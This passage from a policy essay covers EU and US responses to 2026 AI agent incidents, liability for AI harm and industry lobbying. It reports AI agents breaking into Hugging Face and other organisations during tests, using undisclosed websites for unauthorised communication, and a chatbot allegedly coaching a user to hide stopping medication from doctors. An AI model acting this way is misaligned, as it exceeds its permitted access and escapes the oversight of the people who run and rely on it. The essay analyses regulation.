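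The safety questions covered security, monitoring after release and the use of outside evaluators. Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluation but does not require outsiders to do it, although Virkkunen called outside evaluation an obligation under the Act. That requirement comes from the code, so the Commission can more easily demand outside evaluation from OpenAI, which signed the code, than from Meta, which did not.

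On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their summer incidents. These included OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and three cases in which Anthropic's Claude broke into outside organisations during tests. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the office asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

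Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Companies therefore filed some reports under the European rule, while California's rule, as the state interprets it, required none. Her account does not establish whether OpenAI reported the July attack on time, or before it told the public.

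KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules.

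### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious legal defence. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models still used only for research, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue this puts tests inside a laboratory outside the Commission's authority.

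The Act gives the Commission two arguments that it applies before a model's release. First, Article 55 tells providers to reduce risks that come from "the development" of a model, and that duty would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Second, the exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", and OpenAI's test reached Hugging Face's servers. The second argument is weaker because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, while OpenAI meant its test to stay sealed.

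The exemption doesn't help a provider much if its model was already on sale in the EU when it escaped a test. A model that never reaches the market is the hardest case for the Commission, even though it could do as much damage from inside the laboratory. A company could also object to a fine for an attack in July because the Commission gained the power to impose fines three weeks later, although the duties already applied. Only the EU's courts can settle these points.

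SB 53 has no such general exemption, and it has rules on internal use. It therefore covers work inside the laboratory more clearly than the EU rules do, though the EU's duty to report is broader.

### Insight and oversight

*Life 3.0* reports Musk's call for "insight" before "oversight". His advice was for an early stage and did not oppose regulation permanently. By 2024 he was publicly supporting SB 1047.

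The AI Office has about 145 staff, but only around 35 supervise the most capable models, according to the researcher Théophile Touzet, quoted in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. He thinks the job needs more than 150 people. The EU's fixed pay scales slow hiring, because the people it needs can earn far more at the companies they would supervise. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that the unit responsible, A3, had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety.

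The Commission has partly made up for this with outside help. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office and can alert it to dangerous models. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, became the office's lead scientific adviser. The office has also invited bids for technical work, including the evaluation of AI agents. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is building secure environments to test models itself.

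Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, hired researchers from leading laboratories and had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, some of them before release. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it has no power to demand access or stop a release. The US government set up a similar body within the Commerce Department. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also gave it the task of resisting foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to American companies.

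| Body | Staff and money | Access to models | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 145, with some 35 on the most capable models. Initial budget of €46.5 million in 2024 | A legal right since August 2026 | Orders, recalls and fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, as of 2025 | Voluntary, often before release | None |
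| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Much smaller. Congress allowed up to $10 million for 2024 | Voluntary agreements with developers | None of its own |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | New, with most duties starting in January 2027 | No right to test models | Registers developers and writes rules |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | An emergency agency, not a laboratory | No right to test models | Receives reports, but only the attorney general can sue |

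Britain followed the sequence Musk proposed but has not reached the second step, because Parliament has passed no law on frontier models. Washington also built a technical body first, and Congress has given it no statute to enforce. The EU started with the rules, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, before the AI Office existed. The office was still recruiting when the duties began. California heard from its expert group before it passed SB 53, but the law sends the reports it requires to an emergency agency and creates no technical staff to study them.

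The history of the AI Act partly supports Musk. The 2021 proposal overlooked the models that were about to transform the industry, and officials who had followed the research closely might have included them. The Future of Life Institute did notice them, so the knowledge existed outside government. The late standards and the understaffed unit A3 also suggest that the EU passed its rules before it had enough people to apply them.

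Events since August count against waiting, however. According to the Euronews report that Constantin relays, OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and then sent its requests. A government without legal powers sees only what companies agree to show it. Britain has learned a good deal about what models can do this way, but a company has less reason to invite officials in when something has gone wrong.

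The EU now has a right to information that it may not have the experts to check. In November Russell joined researchers, members of the European Parliament and campaign groups in signing an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as those about computing use and test results. They also asked the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

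## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic, the money will go to public budgets, not to the organisations that the company's agents broke into. Victims who want compensation have to sue. Most of the rules that decide these lawsuits are much older than AI, and courts developed them for machines that did what a person had designed or told them to do. Tegmark raised the resulting problem in *Life 3.0* with the example of a self-driving car.

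### One crash under three kinds of liability

A Mrs Arnold hurried across Canal Street in New Orleans without looking, and a Mr Reuther, turning left, hit her with his car. In 1957 a Louisiana court ruled for Reuther because a human being "is not a mechanical robot" and needs a fraction of a second to react. In *Machines Without Principals*, David Vladeck (2014), a law professor at Georgetown University, asked what would happen if the same woman ran in front of a driverless car, and worked through the main kinds of liability.

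Under negligence law, liability depends on whether somebody was careless. When nobody is driving, courts can examine only the conduct of the companies that designed, built and maintained the car. Vladeck expected courts to ask instead whether the car performed as well as other driverless cars and as well as its maker had specified, which is a stricter test than the one Mr Reuther passed.

A product liability claim depends on whether the product was defective. Manufacturing defects, such as a failed laser sensor, are easy to establish because the car did not meet its maker's own specifications. Design defects are harder. If the industry standard is that a car can avoid anything it detects at 12 feet, and this car's sensors could detect Mrs Arnold at 15, she would probably win. If the standard is 15 feet and the sensors could not detect her until 12, her chances are poor. Some American courts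 ask whether a product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, and few people expect a car to stop for someone who darts in front of it. Others would require her to prove that a better design was available at a reasonable cost. She would need an engineer and an economist to testify against the manufacturer's experts, which could cost more than one injured person can afford.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if nobody was careless. In its purest form, the victim does not have to prove a defect either. Vladeck wanted this form for a small group of accidents that nobody can explain. In his example, engineers have programmed a driverless car to avoid hitting people, even if it must steer into a brick wall that its passengers would survive. Instead, the car brakes gently and hits Mrs Arnold. Every part worked, and a jury might find the gentle braking sensible because it protected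 the passengers and the car behind.

Existing law can deal with some unexplained failures. Engineers never agreed on a single cause for the sudden acceleration that thousands of Toyota owners reported, but there were so many similar complaints that a jury could infer a defect. Toyota paid $1.3 billion to settle owners' claims for lost value. A strange event that happens only once doesn't produce a pattern of similar complaints.

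Vladeck gave several reasons for making the car's creators pay in these cases. They can spread the cost over the price of every car, everyone saves the expense of a long technical trial, and a predictable rule may encourage innovation better than a search for fault. He also argued that people hurt through no fault of their own should not bear the loss. That principle is fair, but Mrs Arnold is an odd example of it, because she did not dispute her own negligence. Vladeck expected driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers, so he did not claim that they are unusually dangerous.

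### The car as policyholder

Vladeck mainly suggested that all the companies that designed, programmed and built the car should be jointly liable. He offered his better-known idea, that state law treat the car as a legal person, as an alternative and put most of its detail in a footnote. The car could then hold rights and duties and be sued, as a corporation can. It would have to be insured before anyone could use it. The manufacturer, its suppliers and the buyer might share the premiums, but the policy would belong to the car, and a switch could disable the car if the policy lapsed. Vladeck thought this might be fairer, because owners would contribute too and nobody would have to pretend that the makers had done something wrong.

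He credited the underlying idea to his colleague Lawrence Solum, who wrote about legal personhood for AI in 1992. Sellwood (2017) proposed it as a long-term solution for self-driving vehicles, with the programmer liable in the meantime.

Tegmark (2017) described the idea in *Life 3.0* but left out the joint liability and presented the insured car as Vladeck's answer. He was interested in the incentive insurance would create. Insurers would charge very little for models with an excellent safety record, probably less than they charge human drivers, while nobody could afford to insure cars from sloppy manufacturers. He also sympathized with careful manufacturers, writing that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 deaths on American roads each year, carmakers might receive 16,000 lawsuits instead of 16,000 thank-you notes.

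Tegmark's argument about premiums is sound, but it works no matter who holds the policy. An insurer can charge the manufacturer or the owner according to the model's record, just as it now charges more for some makes of car than others. The benefit he liked therefore doesn't require machines to own property, the prospect that worried him.

*The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2023) notes that an AI could be liable for injuries only if it could own property, since otherwise it would have nothing to pay with. But legislators could let a car hold one insurance policy and nothing else. The law professor Ryan Abbott accepts that it might make sense for vehicles to hold insurance directly if this benefited people, in a passage Heller quotes in *Ryan Abbott wrote*. Abbott compares this to the rights of corporations, which exist only because they are useful to humans. But he does not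 advocate legal personhood for AI.

### Electronic persons and the laws against them

On 16 February 2017, the full European Parliament voted 396 to 123 to adopt the legal affairs committee's proposal, which Russell mocked in *Human Compatible*. Members asked the Commission to draft liability rules for robots and to consider compulsory insurance, as for cars, with a compensation fund for damage that no policy covered. They also kept the committee's idea of electronic persons as a long-term option.

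In 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against giving robots legal status as electronic persons. They argued that Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that it was possible to prove who was liable for the damage they caused. The Commission never proposed such a status. Parliament dropped the idea in October 2020, when it asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for the operators of high-risk AI. It wrote that AI systems did not need legal personality because somebody had nearly always built, deployed or interfered with them.

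Some American states have prohibited legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law denying it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its courts and agencies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. All these laws also cover animals and natural features, which suggests that legislators were at least as concerned about lawsuits on behalf of rivers and lakes. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 deals specifically with AI. It would prevent an AI system from owning property or running a company, and would make its owner or user responsible for the harm it causes.

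The part about running a company addresses a possible loophole. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, put software in control of it under the company's own rules, and then withdraw. The company, as a legal person, could own whatever the software bought. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow this, but a statute that only denies personhood to the software doesn't clearly prevent it. In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed creating "non-human corporations".

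Tegmark's Future of Life Institute has taken a much firmer position on AI personhood than he did in *Life 3.0*. In 2016 its *Digital Analogues* described corporate personhood as perhaps the most obvious model for how the law might treat AI. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, also written for the institute, called AI personhood "a profoundly bad idea" and quoted Tegmark as saying that granting rights to robots "would be the dumbest thing we have ever done in human history".

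Brakel's main point about liability is that personhood would protect companies more than victims. A firm could set up an AI entity, have it take risks the firm did not want to take in its own name, and let it fail when something went wrong. This is a good objection to an AI person with few assets, but it is weaker against Vladeck's car, which could not operate without enough insurance. Brakel also doubts, as Russell did in 2019, that fining a machine or threatening to switch it off would deter it. Neither objection affects compensation when the car is insured, because the insurer pays the injured pedestrian whether or not the car can be deterred.

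The electronic person was never adopted, in the EU or in the United States.

### Who pays for a driverless car today

States that allow driverless cars require insurance, as Vladeck wanted, but the company or the owner provides it. California requires manufacturers to show that they can pay $5 million through insurance, a bond or their own funds. Florida requires $1 million of coverage for fleets that carry passengers on demand. Florida also treats the automated driving system as the vehicle's "operator" while it is switched on, which resembles Vladeck's idea, but the system has no assets and nobody can sue it. Texas treats the owner of the driving system as the operator under its traffic laws.

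Most states decide fault under ordinary negligence and product liability law, and companies often settle before a court rules. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million, so no judge had to decide whether the attempt to pull over was a design defect.

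Juries have more experience with cars that still need a driver than with driverless ones. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided a case about a 2019 crash in which a Tesla killed a young woman while its Autopilot system was on and the driver was looking for his phone. The jury put two thirds of the blame on the driver and one third on Tesla, but ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

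Britain has come closer to the practical side of Vladeck's plan without treating cars as persons. Under a 2018 law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove a defect.

### The directive that Brussels withdrew

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. It was a modest response to Parliament's 2020 request, because victims would still have had to prove that somebody was at fault, though the directive was meant to make this easier.

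Suppose the tool in Ghent that ranks applicants for nursing jobs used data that the company never checked for bias. A rejected nurse who trained abroad would normally have to prove that the company broke a duty, that this affected her ranking, and that she was rejected because of the ranking. The second is the hardest to prove because the evidence is inside the software. Under the directive, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about its high-risk system. If she showed that the company had broken its duty and that this had probably affected her ranking, the court could have presumed that it did, and the company would have had to disprove it. She would still have had to prove that she was rejected because of the ranking.

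The directive did not include strict liability or compulsory insurance, but the Commission would have reviewed the need for them after five years. Industry groups said that the AI Act and the new product rules made the directive unnecessary, and several governments had little enthusiasm for it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering it through Parliament, objected that victims would face different rules in each country.

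### Software as a product

The second proposal from 2022, a revised Product Liability Directive, became law in 2024. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. Lawyers argued for years about whether the 1985 directive applied to software. The new directive expressly covers software, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

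| Point | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the victim could sue | A provider or user of AI who was at fault | The manufacturer, and sometimes the importer or seller |
| Must somebody have been careless? | Yes | No, but the product must be defective |
| Harm covered | Whatever national law compensates, including discrimination | Death, injury, recognised psychological illness, and damage to private property or data |
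| Help with proof | Disclosure of evidence, and a presumption that the fault affected what the AI did | Disclosure of evidence, and a presumption of a defect or of its effect |

When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider its ability to go on learning after sale. A manufacturer is also responsible for defects that its own updates introduce. If the technology's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the victim only has to show that one was likely, and the manufacturer must prove otherwise. Mrs Arnold would have a better chance under this rule than under the American tests.

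The directive also lets manufacturers avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Member states may remove this defence, but most kept it under the old directive. The defence could matter a great deal for AI because, according to Russell, even the people who build the largest models don't understand how they work. A developer might argue that nobody could have predicted a particular failure, though that would be harder if researchers had already described that type of failure.

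A nurse rejected for a job gets nothing from the new Product Liability Directive, because it doesn't cover that harm. EU discrimination law would help her, since it already shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer. A shopkeeper refused a loan because a model confused him with someone else has no such law to use, so the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive matters more to him.

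It is also uncertain whether the directive covers bad advice from a chatbot. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a reader who followed a health tip in an Austrian newspaper and kept grated horseradish on her skin for hours, when the author had meant minutes. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the information, not the paper. The new directive likewise excludes information. It does cover software, including chatbots, but a company could argue that a chatbot's answers are only information. A claimant would reply that the defect is in the software that produces them. No court has yet decided between these arguments under the new rules.

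### American bills on blame

In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not responsible for wrong information its website chatbot had given a passenger about refunds. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected it, and awarded the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Vladeck had worried that a sufficiently independent machine would be nobody's agent, and that its maker might escape responsibility. A plaintiff still has to prove negligence or a defect, and defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that the victim was partly to blame.

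In 2025, Rhode Island Senator Victoria Gu introduced a bill that would have gone much further, but the legislature did not pass it. The bill would have required developers to compensate people other than the user if a model did something that would count as negligence or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, even though neither the developer nor the user intended it. The victim would not have had to show that the developer was careless. But the bill held the AI to the standard of a reasonable human, and the Louisiana court had already excused a human driver, so Mrs Arnold might have lost under the bill too.

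Other bills would protect developers in return for meeting certain standards. The first version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against injury claims, but legislators removed this provision. The federal RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis in June 2025, would give developers immunity from lawsuits over their AI's mistakes when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use it in their work. To qualify, a developer would have to have published specified information about the model and not been reckless. A doctor can reasonably be expected to check a tool's advice, but the patient would have only the doctor to sue, even if the fault was in the tool and the published information did not reveal it.

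The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, takes the opposite approach. It would define AI systems as products nationwide, allow victims and public prosecutors to sue developers over defective design or inadequate warnings, and cancel contract terms that waive these rights. Congress has not passed either bill.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

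The most important ruling so far came in a case against Character.AI, a company that lets users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued it after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots, died by suicide in February 2024. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, refused to dismiss most of the claims. She held that the app was a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and she was "not prepared" at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She also kept Google in the case, because Garcia alleged that it had supplied technology and support.

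Conway's decision allowed the case to continue but did not decide who was responsible, and it does not bind other courts. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury heard the evidence and no higher court reviewed the ruling.

Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A state judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI warned users about errors, and the judge did not accept that releasing a system known to make mistakes was negligent in itself. Every developer knows that language models make mistakes, so the choice between negligence and strict liability matters a great deal for AI.

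The injury cases against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. In its answer to the lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, whose case led to Adam's Law, the company denied causing his death and argued that he had broken its terms of use. AB 316 does not prevent either argument. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group representing plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits in San Francisco. One concerns a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide, and two concern adults who say ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. The lawyers make several alternative claims, including product liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

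The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, make a more unusual argument in a lawsuit filed on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors before she died in February. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers cite OpenAI's published rules for its models. Users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against giving regulated medical advice has lower authority. The lawyers argue that the company therefore knew how to build a firmer safeguard. Vladeck thought Mrs Arnold would struggle to find this sort of evidence, which suggests that a safer design was available and affordable. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that it has since withdrawn the model.

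Eight states have also sued over harm to ChatGPT users, including teenagers, according to a Reuters report cited in Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). No jury appears to have decided a claim that a chatbot killed or injured someone, so the allegations in all these cases remain unproven.

### Strict liability for disasters

In 2024, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, made the fullest argument for strict liability for advanced AI. He argued that courts in negligence cases usually consider whether a developer left out a particular precaution that the victim can identify, and rarely whether it should have built or released the system at all. The ruling for OpenAI in Georgia is consistent with this. If nobody knows how to make a powerful model safe, a developer can take every known precaution, cause a disaster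 and owe nothing. Strict liability would make the developer pay anyway, which would give it a reason to look for new precautions or delay release.

Strict liability partly avoids the difficulty that led Russell to make no recommendations in 2019, because legislators don't have to define a safe system if the developer must pay for the harm an unsafe one does. Courts already apply it to blasting and other activities that remain highly dangerous even with reasonable care. Weil thinks they could treat the development of some advanced AI in the same way. Vladeck rejected this reasoning for driverless cars. Both can be right, because a driverless car replaces something more dangerous and a new frontier model may not.

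One objection to relying on liability is that nobody could pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $500 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is $50 million. It will therefore spend far too little on prevention. If the disaster is bad enough, there may also be no courts left to hear a claim.

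Weil proposes collecting the money earlier. Serious AI accidents may follow smaller ones that reveal the same danger, so he would let courts add punitive damages in the smaller cases for the catastrophe that might have happened. In the example, if such a warning accident has a one in 100 chance of happening, the extra damages would have to be about $95 billion to make up the missing $950 million of expected loss. The developer could survive paying that, but courts probably wouldn't uphold the award. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that they should rarely exceed nine times the actual loss. Legislators could relax the first rule but not the second, which comes from the Constitution. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the kind of accident Weil had in mind, and it caused little actual loss.

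He would also require developers to carry insurance in proportion to the harm their models could do. A developer that considers a disaster impossible will ignore its liability, but it would still have to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) makes a similar argument for AI generally, citing the discounts that car insurers offer careful drivers, and adds that insurance lets small firms take on risks that only large ones could otherwise bear. Tegmark liked the same incentive to be careful in Vladeck's proposal.

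Car insurers, though, have records of millions of crashes, while nobody has a record of AI catastrophes, so the price of insuring against them would be a guess. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, which suggests that they do not trust their guesses even for smaller losses. If the law required insurance and nobody would sell it, developers could not lawfully release their models. Some people who want proof of safety before release would welcome that, but it would amount to a ban that legislators had not voted for.

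US law on nuclear accidents offers a compromise. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. After a serious accident, all the operators would contribute to a shared pool, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about any damage beyond that. Victims can count on a large sum, and operators have a reason to watch one another's safety. But capping the industry's liability also relieves it of responsibility for the worst accidents, the kind Weil wants developers to worry about. None of the EU or state laws on frontier models requires developers to insure against a catastrophe.

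## Company lobbying, incidents and federal attempts to override the states

In *Human Compatible*, Russell wrote that Silicon Valley opposes regulation of any kind, and he hoped it would not take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to change that. *Life 3.0* raises the possibility that the most safety-conscious companies would favour rules that force careless rivals to match their standards. Since 2025, parts of the industry have opposed regulation, while others have supported rules of this kind.

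### Who backed and who fought the state bills

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it, for reasons close to the argument in *Life 3.0*. Anthropic (2025) argued that without such a law, companies building ever more powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It wanted "a level playing field" on which every large developer had to disclose.

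Anthropic gave up little by endorsing SB 53. It wrote that the bill would formalise what it and many other leading developers already did, and it preferred the bill to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's attempt. It also asked for some things that SB 53 lacked, including more detail about developers' tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. Legislators had already removed a similar power, which would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the bill covered.

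Most trade associations behaved as Russell expected. A September 2025 committee analysis from the California Legislature lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents of SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless legislators amended it. The Consumer Technology Association also lobbied against it, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*. The bill still passed, but besides the cuts to penalties and incident reporting, legislators responded to these objections by raising the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million and dropping independent audits. The audits would have begun in 2030 and were the only provision under which outsiders would have checked companies' claims.

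New York went through much the same process. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. The Chamber told her, less than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, that the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today". The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbyists in the state, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Rather than veto the bill, Hochul proposed a rewrite, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators then won back some of what she had cut, City & State (2025) reports.

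OpenAI's position is harder to classify. In March 2025, Axios (2025) wrote that the leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to a message about growth and beating China. By 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as models for a future federal law. Its president, Greg Brockman, had meanwhile helped fund a campaign to weaken the RAISE Act.

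### Money in the 2026 elections

That campaign came from Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Its other main funder was Andreessen Horowitz. According to the San Francisco Public Press, Leading the Future spent three months trying to steer the RAISE Act towards its preferences and publicly attacked one of the act's authors, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. A rival network, Public First, supported candidates who wanted stricter rules. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

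| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman and other technology investors | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei, and other safety advocates |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
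| Bores's primary in June | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. The Bores primary was a more direct contest between the two groups, and the side that spent less won. But Leading the Future lost some of its support because of the victory. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself in October.

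Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the super PACs then changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. He found from election filings that only 5 percent of the two biggest networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, as HR NEWS (2026) relays in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. The largest exception was in South Carolina, where a super PAC linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

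Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida. Donalds then came out in favor of state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new House members include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. That is not necessarily a mandate for laws on frontier models. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasises anger about data centres, and voters who object to a data centre nearby may have no opinion on safety frameworks.

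The Democrats also lack the votes to pass such a law by themselves. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them, and President Trump could still veto it. Opponents of regulation need to block a bill at only one of these points, so their spending has more effect than the election results suggest.

### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to make safety requirements compulsory. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, called for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents, and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned in December. He also endorsed four California bills. SB 813, AB 1405 and SB 1119 cover outside assessments, auditors and children's chatbots. AB 1864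 would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders, a physical safeguard of the kind that Lofgren and Eshoo had preferred to SB 1047.

Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* says the company had lobbied against some of them. The legislature had already passed all four when OpenAI endorsed them, so the endorsement can't have won them any votes. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day.

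Lehane attributed the change to a "recent jump in capabilities", not to the summer's break-ins, but the timing suggests that the incidents mattered too. The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents* reports that the call followed a Reuters investigation, which found that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communication. Anthropic disclosed its fourth break-in on the same day. Both companies were also preparing to go public, and investors and voters may want to know that someone is checking them.

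Critics close to the White House suspect the large companies of seeking rules that would protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs. The charge about costs is weak, because OpenAI wants the rules to cover only the few laboratories at the frontier and to leave start-ups alone. A large company could benefit more from federal preemption of state laws. OpenAI said in its June agenda that once a comprehensive federal framework existed, it would support overriding state laws on the same risks. If that framework were weaker than the state laws, OpenAI would have lighter duties than it has now.

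Russell's description fitted most of the industry's lobbying in 2025. It still fits the investors behind Leading the Future, but it no longer fits two of the leading developers. It did not take a disaster like Chernobyl to change their positions, since Anthropic supported SB 53 ten months before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Attempts to override state laws

Companies that dislike state rules can ask Congress to preempt them. The first attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters put in a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it.

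President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to federal broadband money not needed for building networks. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The loss of funds only pressures states to reconsider. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order.

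The order's main target was Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act regulated AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one based mainly on notices, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change. The privacy group EPIC said that the new version lacked many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

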